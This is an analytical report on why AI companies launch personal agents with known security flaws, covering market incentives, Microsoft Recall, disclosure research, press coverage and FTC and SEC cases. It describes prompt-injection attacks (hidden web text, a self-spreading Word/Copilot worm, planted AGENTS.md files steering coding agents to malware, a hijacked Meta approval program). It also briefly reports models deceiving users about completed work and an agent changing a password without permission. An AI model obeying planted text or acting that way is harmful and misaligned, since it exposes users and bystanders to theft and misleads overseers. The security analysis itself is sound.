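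Independent testing should help, but Anderson warns that it matters who pays. Under an early American scheme, the government evaluated the products it was going to rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the seller paid for the evaluation and could shop around for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic paid for the Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code. There is no sign that Trajectory Labs was lenient, but customers see only the tests that a company chooses to commission and publish.

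### The advantage of being first

Software is expensive to write and cheap to copy, it often becomes more useful as more people use it, and switching is a nuisance for customers. Anderson argues that markets like this tend to end up with one dominant company, so companies benefit from entering early. He thought Microsoft's supposed habit of planning to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was perfectly rational in such a market, though cynics blamed Bill Gates personally for it.

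Suppose two companies are developing agents for the same million customers, each worth $100. A company that launches now will have to spend $20 million on repairs and compensation. If only one launches now, it wins 800,000 of the customers, and otherwise the two companies split them equally. One company's profit then depends on what its rival does:

| | Rival launches now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
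| Launch now | $30 million | $60 million |
| Wait | $20 million | $50 million |

Suppose two rival companies each earn $10 million more by launching now than by waiting, whatever the other does. Both therefore launch and earn $30 million each, although they would have earned $50 million each if both had waited. A rule requiring both to wait would solve this problem, which neither company can solve alone.

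In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI, saying companies already have incentives to build safe systems, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). Those incentives may explain part of Muse's delay, but commercial pressure can also push a company to launch earlier than it would like, as the table shows.

Personal agents meet only some of Anderson's conditions. An agent that has learned a user's habits and holds the logins to a dozen accounts is tedious to replace, which favours the first company to release one. But an agent doesn't become much more useful to its user when other people have one too, and serving each extra user isn't close to free. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that Muse's paid tiers help cover the cost of computing for heavy users. Being first may be worth less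 than it was for Microsoft, but executives who believe in the advantage will still hurry to release their products.

### Losses that fall on someone else

A company might make an extra $10 million by launching three months early, while the flaws in its product cause $30 million in losses. If the company bears only $5 million of those losses, it gains $5 million by launching early, even though society as a whole loses $20 million. If it had to pay the whole $30 million, it would wait.

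Anderson's best evidence for this comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. The countries no doubt differed in other ways too.

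AI agents look more like the European cash machines, because Meta's terms and Anthropic's help page both make users responsible for what their agents do. Courts may not uphold all such terms, but a user would first have to show that a theft happened through the agent, and the company holds most of the records.

Customers don't bear the whole loss either. *Information Security Economics* says that Camp and Wolfram compared insecure computers to air pollution in 2000, because the owner of an insecure machine doesn't pay the full cost of connecting it to the internet. Anderson quotes the economist Hal Varian's similar point that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers, but not even $1 to stop those computers from being used to attack Amazon. Someone choosing an email agent will think about their own bank details before the secrets their friends have sent them.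 Even a perfectly informed customer may therefore demand less security than everyone affected would want.

### Do investors punish companies for flaws?

Share prices give a rough measure of what a flaw costs the product's maker. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) examined 147 announcements of flaws in the products of 18 software companies. Its event study estimated how each company's shares would have moved that day given the rest of the market, and attributed the difference to the announcement. On average, the company lost about 0.6% of its market value, or $0.86 billion. It lost more if the flaw was severe or became public before a patch was ready.

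So investors do notice flaws, but the dollar figure is large mainly because the companies were large. Shares in a big technology company often move by more than 0.6% on an ordinary day. A company that expects a new product to add several per cent to its value would still launch it.

The share price falls after a flaw is announced, so a flaw that never becomes public causes no such loss. Because the loss is larger when there is no patch, companies have a good reason to fix a reported flaw before the researcher publishes it, but much less reason to search for flaws before launch. These results come from older software, and several makers of AI agents have no publicly traded shares.

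### Four personal agents

The popularity of OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger's open-source assistant, showed in early 2026 that many people wanted a personal agent. Users connect it to their messaging apps and decide what else it can access. Willison reported that after two months, more than 114,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, which is roughly like bookmarking it. The risks were also public. Axios reported that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and then posted that it had deleted files from her Mac.

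Three large companies followed with agents of their own:

| Agent | Date | What it can do | What its maker promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Spark (Google) | Announced in May 2026 as coming soon | Works in Gmail, Calendar, Drive and other Google apps | A fresh isolated machine for each task, checks on outgoing traffic, no passwords shown to the agent |
| Muse (Meta) | Released on 8 September 2026 | Sends email, fills in forms, books travel and buys things | A separate machine for each user, and a program that approves whatever leaves it |
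| Dots (OpenAI) | Released on 29 September 2026 to paying ChatGPT users | Works continuously in the apps a user connects, for example scheduling meetings and arranging travel | A protected workspace, rules the user can set, and a separate check before the agent acts |

The details about Dots come from OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

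Dots came out exactly three weeks after Muse, but the timing is weak evidence that OpenAI was rushing to catch up. OpenAI presented Dots at its annual developer conference, just as Google had presented Spark at its own, and companies plan such events well in advance. No public evidence shows that either company moved its date because of a rival.

OpenAI had also just held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), one reason was that the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched Dots less than a day after announcing this. A company interested only in speed probably wouldn't have drawn attention to the problem so soon before a launch. Holding back the model didn't prevent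 the launch, though, because Dots could run on the older GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence about Muse is much stronger. On 9 October, the New York Times reported on an August meeting at which Zuckerberg discussed Instinct, a 14-employee start-up whose agent was quickly becoming popular. According to 凤凰网's Chinese account, *Meta发布AI智能体Muse* (2026), three people familiar with the meeting said that Zuckerberg feared losing Meta's competitive edge and approved Muse's release despite the risks. Two of them said that Wang and Nat Friedman, who ran Meta's AI products, knew about safety problems in recent tests. In one test, Muse had changed a user's password without permission.

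Jornal 24 Horas (2026), in *Zuckerberg ignorou riscos de segurança*, reports that a Meta spokesman denied that Instinct had changed the company's plans and defended the earlier delays as time well spent. *Meta a-t-elle précipité le lancement de Muse pour devancer un concurrent ?* (Loupia, 2026) retells the story, but all three accounts rely on the same anonymous sources. Even so, three people describing what Zuckerberg decided and why are far better evidence than the closeness of two dates.

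Competition and caution both seem to have influenced when Meta launched Muse. Development sped up after OpenClaw became popular, yet Meta still held the product back for about five months. If the New York Times' sources are right, OpenClaw's success ended the delay. The engineers' emergency work on Muse's virtual machines, which began on 27 August, suggests that the security work was not finished when Meta settled on a launch.

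### Getting used to risk

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different kind of explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to reach them, but engineers found damaged rings after several flights. Each of those shuttles had returned safely, so NASA began accepting some damage, and later accepted more. In January 1986 the seal failed in cold weather. Challenger was destroyed 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven crew members died (Wright, 2025, *Normalization of Deviance*).

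Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, each decision seemed reasonable given the one before, and the managers did not knowingly risk the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Her explanation differs from the economic ones, in which a company sees the danger and launches because doing so is profitable.

In December 2025 Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI. A language model's output is unreliable, especially when an attacker can influence what the model reads, but companies increasingly let that output trigger actions that matter. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the companies relax and may eventually drop human oversight. Rehberger writes that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*).

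ChatGPT's early history comes closest to this pattern. OpenAI twice expanded the product without fixing a data leak that Rehberger had reported, and no public disaster followed. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's staff had come to think of the flaw as normal or were just busy with other things. The August meeting at Meta fits Vaughan's theory badly because, according to the New York Times, the people there had discussed the risk and decided to accept it.

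The comparison with Challenger has other weaknesses. NASA's engineers could inspect the scorched O-rings, while the theft of someone's email may leave no trace that anyone notices. Criminals also choose when to attack. They may ignore a weakness for years and then exploit it everywhere in a week, so a record without incidents is even less reassuring for software than it was for the shuttle. Finally, NASA departed from a standard it had set for itself, whereas many AI companies announced from the start that their agents were vulnerable to prompt injection, so they had no stricter standard to depart from.

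### The disaster that hasn't happened

In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted in January 2026 that coding agents would have a "Challenger disaster" in security within a year. He admitted that he too ran these agents with far too much access, and that whenever his computer survived he thought, "oh, it's fine". The worst case he imagined was a worm, a prompt injection that infects a programmer's computer and then adds itself to the software packages the programmer publishes. He acknowledged that he makes a prediction like this every six months and that "every six months it doesn't happen".

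By early December nothing on that scale had become public. The February theft of Cline's publishing key followed part of the route Willison had described, but the altered program did little harm and didn't spread on its own. In March, PromptArmor showed that text planted in a code project could make Snowflake's Cortex agent run malware. Snowflake fixed the flaw.

Two later reports make such a worm more plausible. Willison describes one that Håkon Måløy demonstrated in July, which spreads through Microsoft Word. Hidden instructions in a document cause Copilot to copy them into any new document it helps write, and that document can then infect others. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before publication but had no fix for the whole class of attack. In September, The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reported that four leading coding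 agents shared a flaw. A criminal who can use one method against all four has many more potential victims.

The closest case to a real attack was found in October. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (Marc David, 2026) relays a report from the company Forever Security, which found a file in a customer's Downloads folder that contained instructions for coding agents to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran but couldn't find out how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code.

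Willison's forecast looks likely to fail again, at least for 2026. In August he wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong. If he is, it may be partly because models have become harder to manipulate. But a forecaster who keeps renewing a prediction will eventually be right about almost any possible event, so neither the lack of a disaster so far nor a future one would be strong evidence of how dangerous these products are.

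### The case for releasing early

Companies have a reasonable case for releasing products with known weaknesses. Known losses from prompt injection are small, and people who use agents to handle email or write software benefit every day. A company that waited for a complete fix might never release its product.

The small losses so far are a weak guide to future ones, because they come mostly from products that could do less. An assistant that summarises email can leak the email, while Muse can also spend money. According to 凤凰网, Muse had more than 6.6 million downloads and 1.8 million daily users by early October, so a fault that did no harm in a small test could soon cause harm.

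A limited preview can also reveal flaws that a laboratory would miss. Anderson explains that different testers find different bugs, so if two people search a huge program, the one with far less time and staff will probably still find a bug that the other missed. For example, Meta ran a private bug bounty before launching Muse, but outsiders still found serious flaws within weeks.

But most of those outsiders needed only test accounts, and a company can invite people to attack accounts that hold invented data before it accepts anyone's real mail. Muse's release also wasn't very limited, since anyone in the United States could use it for free. OpenAI was more cautious with Dots, which it released first to paying users. The preview argument doesn't justify a release when someone has already reported the flaw, as with Claude Cowork.

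Protections make products less useful, which is why OpenAI left Lockdown Mode optional, but some reduce usefulness very little. Anthropic closed the gap in Cowork by checking whose key a request carried, which took nothing away from honest customers. A company can reasonably say that a design like CaMeL would severely limit its agent, but that doesn't excuse leaving open a leak that it could close with little effect on the product.

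The defence is weakest where it relies on users having accepted the risk, because many of the people at risk aren't users. If a mailbox holds messages from 500 people, only its owner agreed to let an agent read them. In the incident Paul reported, the woman whose Signal message Muse read had only written to her sister. Instagram users lost their accounts because strangers talked to Meta's support chatbot. The programmers who installed the altered version of Cline had no say in whether Cline let Claude read reports from the public. Employees often use whatever assistant their employer has switched on.

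These people can't protect themselves by reading a warning or switching to a competitor. A company that wants to rely on consent would have to limit an agent to material that belongs to the person consenting, which is hardly possible for an email agent.

### Deception or disorganisation?

A company can advertise security while its own staff are recording failures without anyone lying. At a large company, one team writes the announcement from a description of the design, another keeps the list of faults, and a third receives reports from outsiders. Even if each team honestly writes what it knows, the company's public statements can conflict. The public record of Claude Cowork's flaw is at least as consistent with a failure to pass on a report as with a cover-up.

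To show deliberate deception, one would need evidence that someone who wrote or approved a statement knew it was false, or knew that what it left out would mislead people. Internal documents could reveal this:

- A list of who received the test results and when would show whether the people responsible for the announcement could have known.
- Earlier drafts would show whether a security engineer had asked for a caveat, and who removed it and why.
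- The record of the launch decision would show which open flaws the executives had accepted.
- Messages sent after the launch would show whether the company tried to correct a claim once it learned better.

An executive who arranged not to hear about problems would be harder to catch, because the written record might look the same as a badly organised company's. An investigator would look for people who tried to raise a problem and were told not to put it in writing.

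Huamani (2026), in *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns*, reported that Sam Altman introduced Dots without mentioning the security concerns about OpenAI's most advanced models. OpenAI had not hidden the information, since it published its long post on the safety of Dots the same day and had disclosed the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra the day before. But people who only watched the speech got a rosier picture than people who read everything.

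Meta's case is more troubling because, according to the New York Times, the executives in charge of Muse knew about the failed tests before its release. If so, Meta can't explain the launch by saying they hadn't been told. This still doesn't prove that Meta lied in the announcement, because no public evidence shows who approved the wording or whether those people thought the engineers had fixed the problems by 8 September.

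## Does press attention change what companies fix or delay?

In June 2024 Microsoft withdrew an AI feature called Recall five days before its planned release, after more than three weeks of bad publicity. Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so that Windows users can later search everything they have seen. AI running on the computer itself reads and indexes the pictures, but Recall isn't an LLM chatbot, and the known attacks on it don't use prompt injection. The case is still relevant because Microsoft made dated public statements before and after the criticism, so readers can see what changed. Like a personal agent, Recall also keeps a large store of private information in one place, which makes it a similar target for thieves.

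### The withdrawal of Recall

On 3 May 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to put security before everything else. His memo, *Prioritizing security above all else* (2024), cited a US government board's findings about an attack on the company the previous summer. Nadella promised that products would have their protections switched on by default, and that part of senior executives' pay would depend on progress in security. He told employees to "do security" if they had to choose between it and another priority, such as a new feature.

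Seventeen days later Microsoft announced Recall for Copilot+ PCs, a new line of computers that would go on sale on 18 June. By 22 May privacy regulators were already asking the company about it (Meyer, 2024, *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows’ incoming Recall AI feature*).

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work at Microsoft, got the company's unreleased Recall software running on a computer without the special chip it was supposed to need. His *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* explains that Recall turned each screenshot into plain text and stored the text in an ordinary database file in the user's folder. The file kept messages after the user deleted them, and Recall did not leave out financial information.

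Microsoft had stressed that the data was encrypted and never left the computer, and the BBC had reported the company's assurance that hackers could not reach it remotely. That kind of encryption protects the data on a stolen laptop, but once the owner logs in, Windows decrypts the files for any program the owner runs, including a malicious one.

Beaumont tested the assurance with a common type of malware that collects passwords. Microsoft's security software detected the malware but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the malware had taken the Recall data. Willison (2024) quoted this test in *1st June 2024*, adding that malware could now target a single file. Android Authority pointed out that several days of text took up only about 90 kilobytes, so even an alert user would have struggled to notice the theft. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a free program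 called TotalRecall that extracted the data.

Beaumont held back the technical details to give Microsoft time to act. He quoted the instruction from Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and wrote that customers would now find out whether Nadella had meant it.

On 7 June Microsoft announced three changes to Recall in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to prove they were present through the Windows Hello login system before they could search it. Windows would keep its screenshots encrypted until the user had done so, and Microsoft had also encrypted the search database. The company still planned to release Recall on 18 June, but on 13 June it moved the feature to a programme for volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows.

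Microsoft released Recall to Windows Insider volunteers on 22 November 2024, according to its *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). It announced the general release on 25 April 2025 in *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025). Recall was by then ten months late and still labelled a preview.

Microsoft attributed the June changes to "a clear signal" from customers. Journalists were not the only source of pressure. Regulators had asked questions, two researchers had working demonstrations, and critics could quote a recent promise from Nadella's memo. But the changes closely matched the published complaints. Beaumont had objected that Microsoft called Recall optional while leaving it on by default, and about a week later Microsoft turned it off by default. It seems most likely that publicity as a whole caused the delay,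 and that nobody can separate the newspapers' effect from the researchers'.

The critics were also lucky in their timing. No customer yet depended on Recall, and Microsoft could sell the computers without it.

### The same researcher, two years later

Publicity had much less effect in 2026. Microsoft had rebuilt Recall so that it decrypts the data only inside a protected area of memory called an enclave. Hagenah found the encryption sound and the enclave "rock solid". But to show users their pictures, Recall hands the decrypted contents to an ordinary program. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, malware running under the user's account, without administrator rights, can insert its own code into that program and copy everything after the user logs in to Recall.

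Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on 6 March and included source code. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall", and defended that decision when the finding became news.

Microsoft's position has some merit. Programs that run under the same Windows account can often interfere with one another, and PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* suggests that a full fix would probably mean overhauling the foundations of Windows. But in the design description it cited in its defence, Microsoft claims that the design "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to ride along with a user authentication". Hagenah's program appears to ride along in exactly this way. Malware could take screenshots without Recall, but it would have to wait for something valuable to appear, whereas Recall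 already has months of screenshots to copy.

The two outcomes differ partly because the later flaw would have been harder to fix. In 2024 Microsoft could answer critics by changing a default, adding encryption and delaying the release. In 2026 the product was already on sale and the remaining weakness was tied to Windows itself. The people at risk were also only a fraction of all Windows users. A year after the release, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft’s Windows Recall still raises security* (2026).

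Bad publicity may have a slower effect on what companies build next. Microsoft is testing an app that stores only what the user chooses to save (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*). In August 2026 OpenAI added Computer History to ChatGPT's Mac app, a feature that remembers what people do on their computers. It is off by default for the business and professional plans, and it records clicks and typing instead of the screen. Windows Central's headline, *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac*, suggests the reputation OpenAI had to avoid. But OpenAI may have chosen this design because a log of clicks is more useful to an agent than screenshots, and a record of everything someone types can still do harm.

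### Does publication speed up repairs?

One product can't establish a general rule, but economists have studied the question in a larger sample of older software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC, a US centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors, with records from SecurityFocus, a website that published them. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that publishing a flaw immediately brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

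Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched severe flaws sooner, and that open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones. Vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled, perhaps because they communicated better with the centre or trusted its analysis. So it matters who delivers a report, as well as whether it is public.

Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-examined the group's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003 and found that, in the raw figures, public flaws took longer to patch than privately reported ones. This could be because researchers tend to report the worst flaws privately and vendors fix those first, rather than because publicity slows vendors down. The blog therefore used a Cox model, a standard method for studying how long something takes, to adjust for severity, year and type of vendor.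 It then estimated that privately reported flaws took about 35% longer to patch than public ones. An updated model raised the estimate to 63%.

The blog seems to have read the first of those models backwards. A Cox model estimates how likely an event is at each moment, and the event here is the release of a patch, so a positive number means an earlier patch. The average figure for private reports is positive, which links them to quicker patches on average, though the model links them to slower ones in 2003. Severe flaws and open-source software also have positive numbers, and Arora and colleagues found that vendors patched both faster, which supports this reading.

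The blog calls the quality of its own model "very poor", so it can't refute the 2006 study. It doesn't confirm the study either, and the 29-day figure is best taken as one estimate from one period.

Applying that estimate to AI products is even harder. The vendors in these records mostly had to write a patch and get customers to install it, whereas Superhuman disabled its vulnerable features in a weekend. No patch exists for a model's general tendency to follow planted text, so disclosure can't speed one up. "Disclosure" in these studies also means that a flaw's details were public, perhaps on a website that only specialists read. The research therefore measures the effect of publication and provides little evidence on whether a story in a national newspaper adds to it.

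Publishing a flaw can also help attackers. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes research on how releasing ready-made attack code affects whether attackers or defenders act first. For about nine of the 15 months studied, attackers exploited flaws faster than organisations patched them. The risk is smaller when a company has already fixed an AI product on its own servers, because customers have nothing to install. It is larger when a flaw is still open, as with Grok's chat histories, because users can do little except stop using the product.

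### What makes a story

Three problems with Microsoft's Bing Chat became public in February 2023 and received very different amounts of attention. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, including its internal name, Sydney. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published a conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Greshake and colleagues showed that hidden text on a web page could take control of the chatbot.

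After Roose's conversation became famous, Microsoft quickly limited chats to five exchanges because it had found that long ones could confuse the model. The hidden-text attack got attention mostly from the technical press, although it was the only one of the three that let a stranger make the chatbot act against its user. The new limit didn't prevent this attack, because hidden text can work in the first exchange.

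When a chatbot declares its love for a user, any reader can understand the story, and a reporter can print the transcript as proof. A leaked system prompt is nearly as easy to cover, because a reporter can quote it and readers enjoy seeing a company's private instructions. Yet few of the prompts that Yang and colleagues later extracted contained anything like an access key. Data theft through an invisible image is harder to cover, because the evidence is a line in a server's log and the reporter has to explain why it matters.

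Misbehaving agents are also easy to write about because the harm is familiar. When an OpenClaw agent deleted messages from Summer Yue's inbox, no attacker was involved and nobody else lost anything, but everyone understands losing their email. General reporters also cover data leaks when they can read what leaked. Forbes journalists could look through the shared Grok conversations that Google had indexed and find a password. Reporters had no similar material to read from EchoLeak, where the only stolen data belonged to the researchers.

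These examples illustrate a possible pattern but don't prove it. EchoLeak and the flaw in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode did get coverage. Measuring the difference would require counting stories about many flaws of similar severity and allowing for how well known each product was. If the pattern is real, it affects what companies fix, because a communications team that wants a story to end has a reason to remove the most embarrassing behaviour first, which may not be the most dangerous.

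Reporters can also lose useful distinctions when they combine several technical findings into one story. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) covered four pieces of research under a headline that said four teams had broken AI agents and "The flaw is the same one." In one of them, Manifold Security found that Claude's Chrome extension didn't check whether a user's click was real, so another browser extension could fake a click and make Claude's extension read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar.

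A missing check on a click is an ordinary programming mistake that an engineer can correct, while prompt injection has no complete fix. All four findings may share a cause at some level, such as agents trusting things they shouldn't. But a reader who thinks the missing check and prompt injection are the same flaw could excuse Anthropic for not correcting the mistake, or expect too much from a fix.

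### Launch stories and alarming findings

A launch story usually appears before outsiders have had much time with the product, so the reporter has little to go on but the company's description. SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026), an Associated Press report, came out the day after Muse did. The headline accurately attributes the emphasis to Meta, but the summary describes Muse, in the publication's own voice, as running on a "dedicated, secure virtual machine". The machine was dedicated by design, but its security was still an open question that Meta's engineers had been working nights on since August.

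The BBC had a similar difficulty with Recall. When told that hackers can't reach the data, it would have helped to ask whether malware running under the owner's account can read it. A company has to answer that question yes or no, or visibly avoid it, and an outside specialist can comment on the reply. Beaumont's work also shows that testing before release is sometimes possible.

Reporters can make some checks without a specialist's help. They can compare the announcement with the product's help pages. Anthropic's, for example, advised users of Claude Cowork to keep financial documents away from it. They can also ask who tested the product and who paid for the tests. Sometimes the company's announcement already includes the caveat, as OpenAI's launch post for Atlas did, and the reporter only has to put it near the top of the story.

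Unlike the makers, security companies benefit from publicity about flaws. Finding a flaw in a famous product is good advertising for a small company that sells protection, and a frightening description gets more attention than a dull one. Manifold rated its own finding as high severity, or critical if the user lets Claude act without asking. Those ratings may be fair, but Manifold gains from rating the flaw highly. The attack also requires a hostile extension already in the victim's browser, which matters a good deal in judging the danger.

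Reporters still shouldn't dismiss such findings as marketing, because any exaggeration is more often in the description than in the attack. A careful reporter would find out what the attacker needs beforehand, what the victim has to do, how many attempts the researchers made and whether the attack still works. The best evidence comes when a second team with nothing to sell repeats the attack from the written account. If that isn't practical, the maker can at least say whether its engineers reproduced it.

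Claims about cause and effect also depend on accurate dates. GeekWire's article on Recall dates Hagenah's first program to April 2025 and cites a university's warning from the same month. It then describes Microsoft's withdrawal of June 2024 as a response to "criticisms such as these". Hagenah had released the program in 2024, but the university's warning came ten months after the withdrawal and could not have influenced it.

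### Growth after bad coverage, and repairs without any

Muse passed 10 million downloads by mid-November 2026, after two months of critical stories. This suggests that a company can keep its market through weeks of bad press, especially when the product is free and the harm is invisible. If customers don't leave, a company loses one of its main reasons to respond. The coverage may still have had an effect, because Muse might have grown faster without it and some people may have connected fewer accounts.

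Some companies also leave flaws open after the stories appear. The attack on Grok's chat histories still worked when Ars Technica wrote about it, more than two months after xAI learned of the flaw. Companies with competent security teams often recognize a serious leak without press attention. Superhuman began repairs five weeks before PromptArmor published anything, and Amazon fixed the command flaw in its coding agent within two weeks of the report.

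In other cases publicity mattered mainly because it got the message to the right person. Notion had a fix running on the night its flaw became public, and its engineers had apparently not seen the report before then. Slack released a patch after its staff had misunderstood a private warning. A public post can bypass an outsourced screening service or an unread inbox, so these fixes don't necessarily show that either company cared more about its reputation than about its customers.

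Companies may repair a flaw quietly because they expect it to become public, so a quiet repair is not always evidence that publicity is unnecessary. Researchers who report a flaw privately usually intend to publish it later, and the maker knows this. Microsoft finished repairing EchoLeak in May 2025, and Aim Labs' findings became public in June. Microsoft might have worked just as fast on a flaw that was going to stay secret, but it had good reason to finish before customers read about it. Comparing repairs with news stories would suggest that the press played no part in this case.

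## What happens legally when a security claim is false?

A company that makes a false security claim may face a regulator's order, a lawsuit or no consequences. The outcome depends largely on how specific the claim was and what harm followed. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main regulator of claims made to consumers and can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries.

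Under its policy statement on deception, the FTC must show that a company said, omitted or did something likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The claim, omission or practice must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. If a marketing team wrote a false claim in good faith because the engineers never mentioned an unfixed flaw, the company may still have legally deceived its customers.

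### Claims, boasts, warnings and silence

A specific factual claim carries the most risk, because an outsider can show that it is false. Meta promised that nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless its Sentinel program approves it. In the first part of NebuSec's attack, Sentinel let the stolen chats through by mistake. Meta's lawyers could argue that this counted as approval, so the promise was literally true, but few consumers would take "approves" to include mistakes. The argument fails for the second part, in which the researchers took control of Sentinel itself.

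Lawyers call a vague boast "puffery", and it rarely creates liability because nobody can test it. Mark Zuckerberg's claim that Meta built Muse from the ground up for privacy and security is probably an example. The distinction between puffery and a factual claim isn't always clear, though, and a regulator can cite a slogan as evidence when the company failed to do basic security work.

A warning usually helps the company that gave it, but the FTC has long held that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline. Anthropic's help page for Claude Cowork conflicted with the announcement. If Anthropic relied on that page in court, it would have to explain why customers should have read it. The page would also show that the company knew of the danger.

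Saying nothing about security is often a seller's safest legal choice, but it still carries some risk. According to the FTC, selling a product implies that it is fit for the purpose it is sold for. One could argue that an email assistant isn't fit for its purpose if any stranger can empty the mailbox by sending an email. The seller would reply that the assistant works well for nearly everyone, and that no competitor has solved the problem either.

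The FTC can also act against an unfair practice when the company has made no misleading statement. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial harm, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the harm, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. People whose messages are in someone else's mailbox fit the second condition well, because they never chose the assistant.

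### A "security-first" company

The FTC brought a case against Illusory Systems, which traded as Nomad and ran a service for moving cryptocurrency between networks. Nomad advertised the service as "security-first", but according to the FTC's complaint, it released inadequately tested code with a serious flaw in June 2022. Just over a month later, hackers used the flaw to take about $186 million. Nomad recovered some of the money, but its users lost about $100 million.

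The FTC alleged that Nomad had received warnings about inadequate testing. Nomad also had no process for receiving and addressing outside reports of flaws, a failing it shared with several makers of coding agents. The complaint's two counts were that Nomad failed to use reasonable software development practices and that it misrepresented those practices to customers (Federal Register, 2025). The first count would have stood even if Nomad had never advertised its security, because it concerned how the company developed its software.

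The proposed settlement of December 2025 would require Nomad to stop misrepresenting its security, set up a proper security programme and return the recovered money. An independent assessor would check the programme every two years for ten years, and a senior manager would have to certify compliance annually. The settlement included no fine. A company that breaks a final FTC order can face a penalty of up to $51,744 per violation, so the order would mainly serve to deter Nomad from doing the same thing again.

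In 2019 Meta agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken an earlier FTC order by deceiving users about their control over their own data. It is still under an order that forbids it to misrepresent how it protects users' information, so a false claim about Muse would put Meta at greater legal risk than a start-up making the same claim.

It is unclear whether the FTC would bring such cases against AI developers. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that the agency has largely stopped acting against AI companies over what their products can do, and that it took the unusual step of cancelling its own final order against Rytr, a writing assistant. The FTC still pursues false advertising, and DLA Piper (2026) counted three cases about deceptive AI marketing since April 2025. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*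 reports that in August 2026 the agency also finalised orders over an advertising product that supposedly used AI to listen to people's conversations. A false statement about an agent's security would fit better with the false advertising cases than with those over what a product can do.

### SolarWinds and its security page

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, lost its best-known case about security claims. The case involved SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020, hackers widely believed to work for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in a SolarWinds update, which gave them potential access to thousands of its customers. In October 2023, the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, accusing them of overstating SolarWinds' security and understating known risks.

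Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds in July 2024. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) explains that he treated claims in press releases, blog posts and podcasts as "non-actionable corporate puffery". He also dismissed the SEC's complaints about the risk warnings in SolarWinds' filings, which had told investors that the company's systems were vulnerable to attack by foreign states.

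The claims that survived concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, which described how the company controlled access to its systems and what passwords it required. These were checkable facts, and the SEC had alleged that the company's real practices were very different. The SEC's evidence weakened in 2025, when the agency acknowledged that SolarWinds had limited access by job role and enforced password complexity rules during the period in question. The SEC permanently dropped the case on 20 November 2025. SolarWinds and Brown paid no fine and only had to give up any claims against the government arising from the lawsuit.

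The ruling suggests that an AI company takes more legal risk by publishing a detailed technical page than by publishing an enthusiastic launch post. For Muse, the closest equivalent to SolarWinds' Security Statement is Sheasha's long description of the design, which was also Meta's most candid account of what could go wrong. But Engelmayer applied securities law in one district court, and Tannenbaum and Rudawski warn that another court might decide differently.

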